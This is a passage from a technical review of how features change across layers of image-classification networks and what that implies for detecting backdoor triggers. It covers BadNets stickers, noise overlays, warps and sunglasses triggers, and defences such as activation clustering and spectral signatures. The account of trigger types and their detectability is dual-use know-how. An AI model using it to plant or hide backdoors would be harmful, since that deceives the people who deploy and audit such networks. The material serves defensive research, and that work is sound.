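| Complex but not task-specific | A unit that responds to a pose shared by vehicles and mammals |
| Invariant but not task-specific | Complex Gabor units, which respond to an edge whichever side is dark |

A simple feature can also be task-specific. A unit that detects a yellow sticker responds to little more than a coloured square, but in a backdoored traffic-sign network it may be useful only for the attacker's rule. A layer's number also does not show how complex its features are. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) examines a network in which Gabor filters appear only in the third layer.

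Pictures can give some idea of a feature's complexity, but not of how closely it is tied to the training task. Zeiler and Fergus called layer 4 more class-specific than layer 3 because its projections showed things like dog faces. But a picture of a dog's face doesn't show whether the unit would also help a network to recognise sheep or teddy bears. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes the subjectivity of such interpretations as a major limitation of visualisation. Finding out whether a feature is task-specific requires using it for another task and measuring the result.

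### Copying layers from one network to another

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how closely each layer's features are tied to the training task. They define the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which a network can use them for task B. A layer's generality therefore depends on how similar A and B are.

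They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each group. For each n from 1 to 7, they then built new networks as follows:

1. Copy the first n layers from the network trained on A.
2. Give the remaining layers new random weights.
3. Train the result on B, either freezing the copied layers or fine-tuning them, which means letting them change along with the rest.
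4. As a control, do the same with the first n layers of a network already trained on B.

A network trained normally on B classified 62.5% of test images correctly. Yosinski and colleagues plot the accuracy at each n without listing the values, but they describe the pattern for frozen layers in detail.

| Layers copied | Control, with layers from B | Transfer, with layers from A | Main cause of the transfer loss |
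|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as 62.5% | Almost the same | Almost no loss |
| 2 | Same as 62.5% | Almost the same | Almost no loss |
| 3 | Lower | Slightly lower | Broken co-adaptation |
| 4 and 5 | Lowest | Clearly lower | Broken co-adaptation |
| 6 | Nearly back to 62.5% | Clearly lower | Task-specific features |
| 7 | Nearly back to 62.5% | About 8 points lower | Task-specific features |

Task-specific features cannot explain the control's loss of accuracy, because its frozen layers are reused on the task they were trained for. Those layers can also still support the original accuracy, since putting the original upper layers back would restore it. The accuracy lost at the middle layers must therefore come from training, which did not find new upper layers that worked as well with the frozen ones. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that units in adjacent layers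 had developed together and depended on each other in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn alone.

The control makes it possible to divide the transfer loss into two parts:

total loss = (baseline − control) + (control − transfer)

The first bracket measures broken co-adaptation, and the second measures how specific the features are to A. Without the control, the drop at layers 4 and 5 would have suggested that these layers were already specialised.

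Fine-tuning removed the loss in the control. Networks with fine-tuned layers from A beat the baseline by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when they kept at least five layers. Longer training does not explain this, because the transferred networks also beat the fine-tuned controls, which trained for just as long, by 1.4 points on average. So the deep layers learned on A contained something useful for B, even though they worked less well when frozen.

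A random split produces two similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, for example, and each half receives six or seven of them. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also divided the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. With seven frozen layers, the transfer loss was 8 points for the random split and 25 for this one. Both experiments used the same architecture and copied the same number of layers, so the same layer can be fairly general relative to one task and much more specific to another.

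Even features learned on the distant task were better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers had random weights and was close to chance with three or more. Yosinski and colleagues caution that random layers might work better in other settings. Earlier work on smaller networks had found random filters almost as good as learned ones.

Freezing more layers leaves the new network fewer ways to adapt, so accuracy should decline somewhat as n increases whenever the tasks differ. The size of the decline is more informative. With similar tasks, the last hidden layer still supported about 87% of the baseline accuracy, which would be unlikely if it detected only the classes it was trained to recognise.

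### Classifiers on successive layers

Zeiler and Fergus got what looks like the opposite result. They froze their ImageNet network, trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of several layers, and tested it on two other photo collections, using 30 training images per class for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256.

| Layer | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
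| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy on the new classes rose with depth, although on Caltech-101 the difference between layers 5 and 7 was within the margin of error. Yosinski and colleagues, by contrast, found that early layers transferred best.

The two experiments differ in what comes after the frozen layers. When Yosinski and colleagues copied only layer 1, they trained seven more layers on top of it, so layer 1 only had to preserve the information those layers would use. The Caltech test trained only a linear classifier on the frozen features. Edges are useful for recognising almost anything, but no weighted sum of edge responses will separate 256 kinds of object well. An early layer can therefore be general and still be a poor basis for a simple classifier.

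The Caltech classes also resemble those in ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus removed the few images that appeared in both collections and retrained their network, but the collections still share many kinds of object. The network beat the best existing results on both Caltech sets, but it scored 3.2 points below the best method on PASCAL, whose photographs show full scenes.

A linear classifier trained on a layer's activations is now usually called a linear probe, the name that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes

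softmax(Wh + b)

and training adjusts only W and b, leaving the network unchanged. A probe can succeed only if the classes are close to linearly separable, which means that weighted sums of the activations can tell them apart.

Later layers can make classes easier to separate, but they cannot add information about the image. Before the rectifier, the vertical-edge filter gives 24 or −24 for an edge, depending on which side is dark, and 0 for a blank patch, so no single threshold separates edges from blanks. A complex Gabor unit gives 24 for either edge and 0 for a blank patch, so a threshold of 12 works, but its output no longer shows which side was dark.

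In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth. The error rose at only one block, from 76% to 77%. To keep the probes small, they averaged each feature map over the image, which leaves one number per channel. This gives deep layers an advantage, since the input has three channels and the last block has 2,048. But between the eighth and thirteenth blocks, which all have 1,024 channels, the error still fell from 77% to 51%.

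Some of the improvement does not depend on learning. Before any training, the probe error in a small network for handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, mostly because of the first rectifier. The probes also predicted the same classes the network was trained on, so they show how useful each layer's features are for the training task. Testing whether the features are specific to that task requires labels from another task.

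### Broad groups of classes

Alsallakh and colleagues found that early layers distinguish broad groups of classes much better than individual classes. Probes for individual classes therefore make these layers look almost useless for the training task. More than 98% of the mistakes made by ImageNet classifiers were confusions between two natural objects or between two man-made ones. In AlexNet, the division between natural and man-made objects was already visible after one pass through the training data, which fits the tendency of lower layers to converge before higher ones.

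They then trained a linear classifier on each layer and scored an answer as correct if it fell in the right group. Early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did, but separating finer groups required deeper layers. In GoogLeNet, no unit in an early layer responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some units in a later layer did.

Separating broad groups, such as animals and man-made objects, may need only simple features. Many animals appear against grass or water, and many man-made objects have straight edges and smooth surfaces, so a classifier could often tell the two groups apart without recognising any object. Alsallakh and colleagues report that group-level features are often based on background, as well as on shape and pose. The features in the early layers help with the task, but they may be just as useful for other tasks.

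Intermediate layers sometimes identify a class more accurately than the last layers. GoogLeNet was less accurate than the shallower AlexNet on a few visually simple classes, such as "ping-pong ball", but a classifier trained on GoogLeNet's intermediate features did better on these classes than GoogLeNet itself.

Alsallakh and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with extra branches that made its convolutional layers predict broad groups of classes, starting with three groups at the first layer. They discarded the branches after training. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%. A different training signal can therefore change what the early layers learn, and the usual split of features between early and late layers is not the only one that works.

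### Late layers that compress

If a network has more layers than it needs, the extra ones may compress the activations instead of building more complex features. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that deep classifiers divide into two parts. The "extractor" makes the classes linearly separable, and the "tunnel" after it compresses the activations while adding little accuracy.

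The start of the tunnel was defined as the layer where a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this was layer 7 of 19 in a VGG network and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel.

Compression was measured by counting the directions in which a layer's activations vary by a non-negligible amount. In the tunnel of the VGG network, this number fell to roughly the number of classes. Activations for images of the same class moved closer together, while the centres of different classes moved apart.

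This compression doesn't harm the training task, but it can remove information that another task needs. Suppose a network learns to separate cats from dogs, and its activations before the tunnel also reflect whether the animal is indoors. If the tunnel moves all the cats towards one point and all the dogs towards another, indoor cats become almost indistinguishable from outdoor ones. Masarczyk and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 using probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. In most of their experiments, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy declined from there.

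Another experiment complicates the idea that the tunnel is specialised for its training classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each stage. They then combined the saved extractors and tunnels.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
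| First task | First task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| First task | Second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
| Second task | Second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Second task | First task | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Swapping the tunnels made almost no difference, but swapping the extractors made a large one. The computation in these late layers was therefore not tied to particular classes, and the tunnel's weights apparently compress whatever classes the extractor has separated. The tunnel's output was still a poor basis for learning other classes. A new classifier for the first task reached 74.4% on the output of the second extractor, but only 56.1% when the activations also passed through a tunnel.

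The swap may have been easy partly because the second tunnel started from the first one's weights, and tunnel layers change little during training. Swapping two tunnels trained separately would be a stricter test. The swap also works poorly when the tunnel was trained on fewer classes than the new task has, presumably because the tunnel leaves too few directions to separate the new task's classes.

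The tunnel effect is much weaker in some networks. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. For each new dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the best accuracy at any layer. A network with 60% accuracy at the last hidden layer and 80% at its best layer would retain 75% of its best accuracy. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80% on average, while 4 had practically none.

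Training on more classes, on larger images, and on randomly cropped and flipped copies each reduced the effect. Cropping and flipping alone raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. In one pair of VGG-style networks, accuracy on new datasets began to decline at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide, but only at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet classification data, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in the 50-layer ResNet.

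This helps to explain why the Caltech results rose or levelled off at the end instead of falling, since that network trained on large photographs in 1,000 classes. It also means that a finding about the late layers of a network trained on small images in a few classes may not apply to an ImageNet network. This matters for backdoor research, because experiments such as those of Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits or a few traffic-sign classes.

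Large vision transformers show a milder form of the same pattern. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues tested 15 of them on 18 datasets, fitting probes at eight points within each layer. The best point was most often in the last layer, but on some datasets it was earlier. When they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe.

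Among models of similar size, taking features from the best point in the network instead of the last output raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points in a transformer trained to classify images, and by 1.7 to 2.4 points in three trained with other objectives. The classifier also had the lowest accuracy to begin with, so it had more room to improve. Still, the difference may mean that late layers specialise because of what the network learns to predict.

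### Depth or the training objective

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared four large networks with different architectures and objectives. ViT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, learned to classify ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 and iGPT are also transformers. DINOv2 learned without class labels, partly by imitating the outputs of another network, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel of an image.

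Their test for low-level features looks at which images a layer places close together:

1. Measure three properties of each image: the share of pixels on an edge, the balance of red and blue, and how much the intensity changes between neighbouring pixels, as a measure of texture.
2. For each property, take the 100 images with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest. This gives nine groups.
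3. Find each image's ten nearest neighbours by their activations in a given layer.
4. Count the neighbours that share at least one group with the image.

If the images were placed at random, 15.2% of neighbours would share a group. In the early layers, over 48% did in each of the four networks. The table shows the results for deeper layers. Its last column comes from a separate test of whether people had given neighbouring images the same names, such as "dog" or "animal".

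| Network | Architecture | Objective | Low-level similarity in late layers | Shared names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Classification | Much lower | Increase with depth |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Classification | Much lower | Increase with depth |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Self-supervised | Close to the early level | Increase with depth |
| iGPT | Transformer | Next pixel | Still high, after a peak of 51% in the middle | Few, with a peak in the middle |

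Of the four networks, only the two classifiers lost low-level features in their late layers, even though one is convolutional and the other is a transformer. If depth alone caused this loss, all four should have shown it. ViT and DINOv2 have the same general architecture but different training objectives, and only ViT lost the features. This suggests that the objective is the main cause.

The iGPT results are especially useful because they show that later layers do not always have more complex features. The model's middle layers grouped images by meaning better than its last layers did. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that an image's meaning helps somewhat to predict a pixel, but that the final prediction depends more on nearby pixels. iGPT's last layers may be closely adapted to the training task, which calls for local detail. Late layers in a classifier become more abstract because class labels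 are abstract.

The comparison has weaknesses. DINOv2 and iGPT each have more than three times as many parameters as either classifier, and a larger network may discard less. For edges and texture, iGPT started well below the other networks and ended only slightly above the classifiers, so its high overall figure depends heavily on colour. The cleanest test would apply the same measure to two networks of the same size and architecture, one trained with labels and one without.

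Nearest neighbours also depend mainly on the features that vary most within a layer. A late layer of ConvNeXt could still carry information about colour in a few directions along which its activations vary little, and a probe might find it there. The test therefore shows that low-level features no longer dominate the layer, but it doesn't show that they are absent.

Another measure, called information imbalance, supports the idea that DINOv2 retains more than the classifiers. For each image, it finds the nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up that neighbour's rank by distance in layer B:

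Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B

With N = 10,000 images and an average rank of 2,000, the imbalance is 0.4. The imbalance is near 0 when A predicts the neighbours in B well and near 1 when A does no better than chance. A late layer of DINOv2 predicted ViT's layers with an imbalance of 0.4 or less, while the imbalance in the other direction was about 0.6. The late layers of DINOv2 therefore seem to contain information that ViT's layers lack, and Mahaut and Baroni suggest that some of it is low-level.

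Architecture had a clearer effect on how smoothly probe accuracy changed from layer to layer. In ConvNeXt, probes for a single class could succeed at one layer, fail at the next few and then succeed again. The most extreme was a probe for pizza, whose accuracy jumped between 50% and 100%. These curves are noisy because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and Mahaut and Baroni held out a tenth of it for testing. But ConvNeXt's curves were rougher than those of the other networks, which were subject to the same noise. The nearly steady improvement that Alain and Bengio found may therefore not hold for every class in every convolutional network.

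If the training objective determines what the late layers keep, a classifier trained on clean data can discard colour and fine texture once it has identified the object. In poisoned training data, the label depends on the trigger, so training favours late layers that preserve the trigger's effect, however simple the trigger is.

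## What it means for a trigger to be visible at a layer

A trigger can be visible at a layer in three senses. The first is presence, which means that someone who knows the trigger can tell from the layer's activations whether an image carries it. The second is separation, which means that the activations of poisoned and clean samples differ enough for someone who does not know the trigger to tell them apart. The third is effect, which means that the trigger changes the activations in a way that leads the network to predict the target class.

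### A test for each meaning

Let h(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x, and let T(x) be the same image with the trigger added.

| Property | What the tester needs | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A copy of the trigger | A probe tells new triggered images from new clean ones |
| Separation | Suspect images, sometimes also clean ones | A clustering or distance measure sets the poisoned samples apart |
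| Effect | A copy of the trigger and control over the activations | Adding the trigger's change to clean activations produces the target class |

To test whether a trigger is present at a layer, the tester adds it to half of a set of images and trains a linear probe, w·h(x) + b, to tell the halves apart from the layer's activations h(x). The trigger is present if the probe's accuracy is clearly above 50% on images it did not train on. A negative result applies only to linear probes, since a more complicated probe might succeed.

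Probes for ordinary classes usually improve with depth, which Alain and Bengio attribute to the last layer requiring separable classes. That requirement applies to a trigger only to the extent that the trigger determines the label, so probes for a trigger do not necessarily improve with depth.

A test for separation must not use the trigger. Activation clustering, for example, divides the activations of each class into two groups. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, instead average the activations of clean target-class images to get a centroid c, and compute each suspect image's cosine similarity to it:

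h(x)·c / (‖h(x)‖ ‖c‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Poisoned samples separate from clean ones if their similarity is reliably lower. The choice of measure can matter a lot. For one attack, with the same threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, cosine similarity detected 99% of poisoned samples and ordinary Euclidean distance only 53%.

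A test for effect has to change the activations. Replacing all of h(x) with h(T(x)) would be uninformative, because every later layer would then receive exactly what it receives from a triggered image. The prediction would change at whichever layer the tester chose, and even at the pixels. A better test isolates what the trigger adds on average:

r = average of [h(T(x)) − h(x)]

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) add r to the activations of clean test images and count how many move to the target class. They also subtract r from the activations of triggered images and count how many return to their original class. If both interventions work, the layer represents the trigger in much the same way for different images, and later layers act on it.

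Moving "towards the target class" means raising that class's score, which can happen without the activations resembling those of genuine members of the class. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the target's score is their sum. If a genuine target image gives activations of 5 and 0, and a triggered image gives 0 and 5, both images score 5, but the cosine similarity of their activations is 0. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports a milder version of this in real networks, where triggered images from other classes were less similar to clean target-class images than those images were to each other.

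### How each can hold without the others

A faint pattern can be present in a network with no backdoor without separation or effect. Suppose a layer has 1,024 activations that vary independently across clean images, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pattern raises half of them by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3. Someone who knows the pattern can flip the signs of the lowered half and add up all the activations. The total averages 0 for clean images and about 307 for triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 32, so the two groups barely overlap.

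A tester who doesn't know the pattern might compare distances. The squared distance between two clean images averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 90. The average between a clean and a triggered image is only 92 higher, so many triggered images would look normal. Because the network has no backdoor, the pattern also doesn't cause it to predict a target class.

Poisoned samples can form a separate cluster at a layer that does not represent the trigger, because they usually differ from clean samples with the same label in other ways too. In the stop-sign attack, the images labelled "speed limit" include stickered stop signs. A network that ignored the sticker could still separate these from real speed-limit signs because they show stop signs. A useful control would be to add stop signs without stickers under the same wrong label. If they fell into the same cluster as the poisoned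 samples, the sticker would not be needed to explain the separation.

An all-to-all attack can in principle have an effect without presence or separation. Suppose that at the last hidden layer a triggered 3 has the same activations as a clean 4, a triggered 4 the same as a clean 5, and so on, with 9 wrapping round to 0. If all digits are equally common, any set of activations at that layer is as likely to come from a triggered image as from a clean one. No probe there could detect the trigger with more than 50% accuracy, even though the trigger changes the network's answer for every image.

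The average direction r would not show this effect either. If e₃ stands for the activations of an ordinary 3, the trigger adds e₄ − e₃ to a 3, e₅ − e₄ to a 4, and so on. Over all ten digits, these changes cancel and r is zero, so the tester would have to compute a separate direction for each digit. Real networks are unlikely to merge the two kinds of image so completely, though the compression that Masarczyk and colleagues found in late layers would bring them closer together.

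Jebreel and colleagues measured a case where a backdoor worked but one particular test, applied at one layer, failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. They planted the backdoor in a network for German traffic signs, using a 2 by 2 square as the trigger, and the attack succeeded on 95.49% of triggered images. Activation clustering, applied just before the fully connected layers, detected 0.30% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 8.84% of the clean ones. It did much better on activations from other layers, so poisoned and clean samples did differ inside the network.

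### How far a small patch reaches

A small patch changes few activations in the early layers. Its footprint at a layer is the set of positions it can influence. This is the reverse of a receptive field, which is the set of input pixels that can influence one activation. Each 3 by 3 convolution with a stride of 1 widens the footprint by one position on every side, so after n of them a 2 by 2 patch has a footprint 2 + 2n positions wide. The table is for an image 32 pixels wide, with padding that keeps the maps at that size and a patch far enough from the edges that they don't cut off its footprint.

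| Convolutions | Width of footprint | Positions | Share of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12 | 144 | 14.1% |
| 8 | 18 | 324 | 31.6% |

A patch in the corner can spread in only two directions, so it reaches at most 9, 49 and 100 positions after one, five and eight convolutions. Like receptive fields, these counts are upper limits. Luo and colleagues' formula for uniform filters implies that most of the influence after eight layers falls within a square about 10 positions wide, or roughly 100 of the 324 positions.

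A small footprint is easy to miss with a distance taken over the whole layer. In the layer of 1,024 activations described above, suppose a filter matches the patch at one position and raises the activation there by 8. This adds 64 to the squared distance between a clean image and a triggered one, which is less than the standard deviation of 90. But the largest activation is usually about 3 in a clean image and about 8 in a triggered one, so the maximum reveals the patch. A real layer has many such maps, which would make the patch even harder to detect with a whole-layer distance.

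Hou and colleagues build their representation from extreme activations. They compare each activation with the usual mean and variance of its map, convert it to a number that is small when the activation is unusual, and keep the smallest number from each map. Both unusually low and unusually high activations therefore count. Each map contributes one number regardless of the map's size, so a patch that covers 1% of a map is not averaged away.

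*UNIT* (2024) compares selected units instead of a whole layer. The researchers used a tool that estimates each unit's contribution to a prediction, and picked the 1% of units in the twelfth layer that mattered most for poisoned samples. In backdoored networks, the activations of these units differed greatly between 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned samples. For comparison, the researchers tested clean networks with a dummy trigger. Because choosing the units required poisoned samples, the result is evidence that the trigger is present at this layer, but not that the layer separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

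Extreme values are less useful for a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In the earlier example, such a pattern changes each activation by at most 0.3, so the maximum hardly changes. A measure that works well for a patch may therefore fail for an overlay at the same layer.

### Which layers could register each kind of trigger

A small patch can affect the output of the first layer. The 2 by 2 square used by Jebreel and colleagues fits inside a 3 by 3 filter, and training could produce a filter that matches it if that helps training. Even without one, edge and colour filters would respond to the square's sides and contrast. But a first-layer filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to the square in the same way wherever the square appears. If only a square in one corner should count, a later layer has to use the position.

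A faint overlay also reaches the first layer, but each filter receives only a little of it. Jebreel and colleagues mixed 10% of a random-noise image into each photograph:

T(x) = 0.9x + 0.1t

In the example with shifts of 0.3, someone who knows the pattern and adds up nine values, as many as a 3 by 3 filter covers, gets a shift of 0.9 standard deviations. Adding up all 1,024 values gives a shift of 9.6 standard deviations. Deeper layers can combine evidence from a larger area, so they could register an overlay more reliably. A shared filter cannot match a pattern that looks different in every part of the image, though it might respond to a general increase in graininess. Karayalçin and colleagues similarly point out that a network has to find different features in different parts of the image to detect an overlay of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty.

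A slight warp moves pixels without adding a pattern of its own. An edge moved one pixel to the left is still an ordinary edge, so a first-layer unit would usually respond to it as it does to other edges. The change at a given position also varies between images. If the warp moves an edge away from the vertical-edge filter described earlier, the filter's output falls for a dark-to-bright edge and rises for a bright-to-dark one. These changes can cancel when averaged, leaving the average direction r close to zero even though the warp has changed many activations.

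Layers that combine edges into lines and curves could detect when a straight side has become slightly wavy. The first layer might still contribute if the warping blurs fine detail in a consistent way. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that, in vision transformers, warps and other subtle triggers cause small disturbances that the network can detect in each image patch separately. If so, an early unit would not need to recognise the whole warp.

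Some attacks use a different pattern for every image. No single template matches them all, so the network must detect a feature they share. If the method that generates the patterns always leaves the same kind of fine-grained artefact, early filters could respond to it. Otherwise, the network may need several layers to turn the different patterns into the same response. A probe trained on many examples could detect the trigger at an earlier layer than r, because r relies on the trigger changing the activations similarly each time.

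An ordinary object can also be a trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) gives the example of sunglasses and defines a poisoned image as a face with an object placed at a certain location and scale. Early layers would respond to the darkness of the lenses and the edges of the frame, but hair or a shadow could also produce dark areas and edges.

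If the glasses were 100 pixels wide, they would not fit inside the 75-pixel receptive fields in layer 3 of the Zeiler and Fergus network, but they would fit inside the 107-pixel fields in layer 4. A unit that can't see the full width might still recognise them from one lens and part of the frame. When the trigger is a combination of objects, a later unit must respond only when all of them are present. The car detector described earlier combines windows and wheels in the same way.

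A face-recognition network without a backdoor may well detect sunglasses too, because they hide the eyes. Finding a unit that detects sunglasses would therefore be poor evidence of a backdoor. The tester would need to know whether activating that unit makes the network identify different people as the same person.

### Inside the BadNets networks

Gu and colleagues identified filters as dedicated to the trigger in two all-to-all digit networks, one with a single bright pixel as the trigger and one with a small pattern. Each network has only 16 first-layer filters, and each filter produces a 24-by-24 map of 576 activations. A single pixel can influence at most 25 activations in each map, and a pixel in the extreme corner can influence only one. The corner was always dark in the clean images, so no natural pattern there competed with the trigger.

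These filters led Gu and colleagues to expect that the deeper layers would represent the trigger in a few units. They looked for such units in a traffic-sign network by averaging the activations of its last convolutional layer separately over clean and stickered images, then subtracting one average from the other. This revealed the three groups of units that seemed to respond only to the sticker. The network had an untargeted backdoor, so the units were not simply detectors for a target class.

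Gu and colleagues conclude that these units are active if and only if the sticker is in the image. Averages cannot establish this for individual images, and a later experiment suggests it is not quite true. In that experiment, they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected ones on clean Swedish traffic signs, and the same units still responded to the sticker. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network built from one without a backdoor.

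They then amplified the suspected units before retraining. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on stickered ones. With a factor of 100, it fell to 59.4% and 30.8%. The larger drop on stickered signs is evidence that the units affect predictions as well as responding to the sticker.

According to the 2019 journal version of the paper, Gu and colleagues multiplied both the incoming weights and the biases of these units. A unit that outputs zero for a clean sign would still output zero after this change, so amplifying it should not affect how the network classifies that sign. Clean accuracy fell by 15.5 points, so at least some of the units probably respond to some clean Swedish signs.

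Information about a sticker can also reach the output of a network that has no backdoor. In the original traffic-sign experiment, the sticker lowered such a network's accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 72.6%.

The dedicated filters and the sticker units come from different networks, but in each network we can infer that both early and late layers carry information about the trigger. In the digit networks, the first layer responds to the trigger and the output changes almost every time, so the trigger's influence must pass through the last hidden layer. In the traffic-sign network, units in the last convolutional layer respond to the sticker. That layer receives the image only through the earlier layers, so each of them must carry information about the sticker, including the first, where Gu and colleagues found no dedicated filter. A probe could test directly whether the earlier layers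 carry this information.

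## The argument for looking at the last hidden layer

In a plain stack of layers, a working trigger leaves some trace in every one, so a defender looking for poisoned samples needs a reason to prefer one layer to another. Chen and colleagues gave a reason for choosing the last hidden layer, which amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Early layers encode low-level features, such as edges, that all images share.
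2. A backdoored network gives poisoned and clean samples the same label for different reasons.
3. The network represents its reasons for a label in its late layers.
4. Poisoned and clean samples with the same label therefore differ most clearly in the last hidden layer.

In the traffic-sign example, the network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects speed-limit features. It gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the activations.

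*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this expectation latent separation. It describes activation clustering and spectral signatures, two 2018 methods that rely on latent separation, as the standard baselines for later detectors.

### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues needs no trusted clean images:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
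2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the images by the class the network assigns to them.
4. Within each group, reduce the activations to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary independently of each other.
5. Split each group in two with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one.
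6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when no data is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without a suspect cluster and then have it classify that cluster. With 15% of a digit class poisoned, the new network assigned 90% to 98% of the removed poisoned cluster to its source class. A quicker check is to compare the sizes of the two clusters, since poisoned digit classes split about 15/85, while clean ones split between 50/50 and 30/70.

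The main test used handwritten digits and an all-to-all attack, with a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also clustered the raw pixels.

| Share of each class poisoned | Clustered on | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Last hidden layer | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| 10% | Raw pixels | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| 33% | Last hidden layer | Nearly identical to 10% | Nearly identical to 10% |
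| 33% | Raw pixels | 90.8% | 86.4% |

The F1 score is high only if the method flags most of the poisoned samples and few clean ones. Flagging half the images at random would give an F1 score of about 17% when 10% are poisoned, so the raw pixels were useless at that poisoning rate.

At 33%, however, they worked fairly well without any network, probably because a poisoned "6" is a 5 with a few altered pixels. The source class may also account for some of the separation in the last hidden layer.

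In a version of the stop-sign attack described earlier, the method sorted every sample correctly at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. At 10% or less, the network did not learn the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also report that detection on the digits improved when they used only the last hidden layer. They find this intuitive because the "low-level" features of early layers are less likely to indicate poison and may only add noise. They give no figures for the comparison. The digit network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so it had three hidden layers if one of the fully connected layers was the output. The result is therefore weak evidence for a claim about networks with dozens of layers.

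The layers' sizes could also explain the improvement. A first layer with 32 maps of 26 by 26 would produce 21,632 activations per image, whereas a fully connected layer might produce 128. In a combined list, the first layer would supply over 99% of the numbers, so distances between images would mostly reflect differences in handwriting. Chen and colleagues warn that distances work poorly on very long lists. Early activations can therefore make this kind of clustering worse even if they contain a clear trace of the trigger.

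### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, expected something similar for a different reason. A trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training should amplify the network's response to it. Poisoned samples should end up far from clean ones with the same label.

Let R(xᵢ) be the activations for image i and R̂ their average over all images with the same label. Let v be the top singular vector of the centred activations, which is the direction along which they vary most. Each image receives the score

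τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂)·v)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

This works if v points roughly from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share ε of the images is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The covariance of the mixture is then

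Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is extra variance along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Separation here means that some threshold on the distance from R̂ along v has less than a share ε of the clean images above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it.

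If 10% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, which adds 5.4σ² of variance along Δ. If 1% are poisoned, the averages must be 24.5σ apart. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' remark that latent separation can be harder to see at low poisoning rates.

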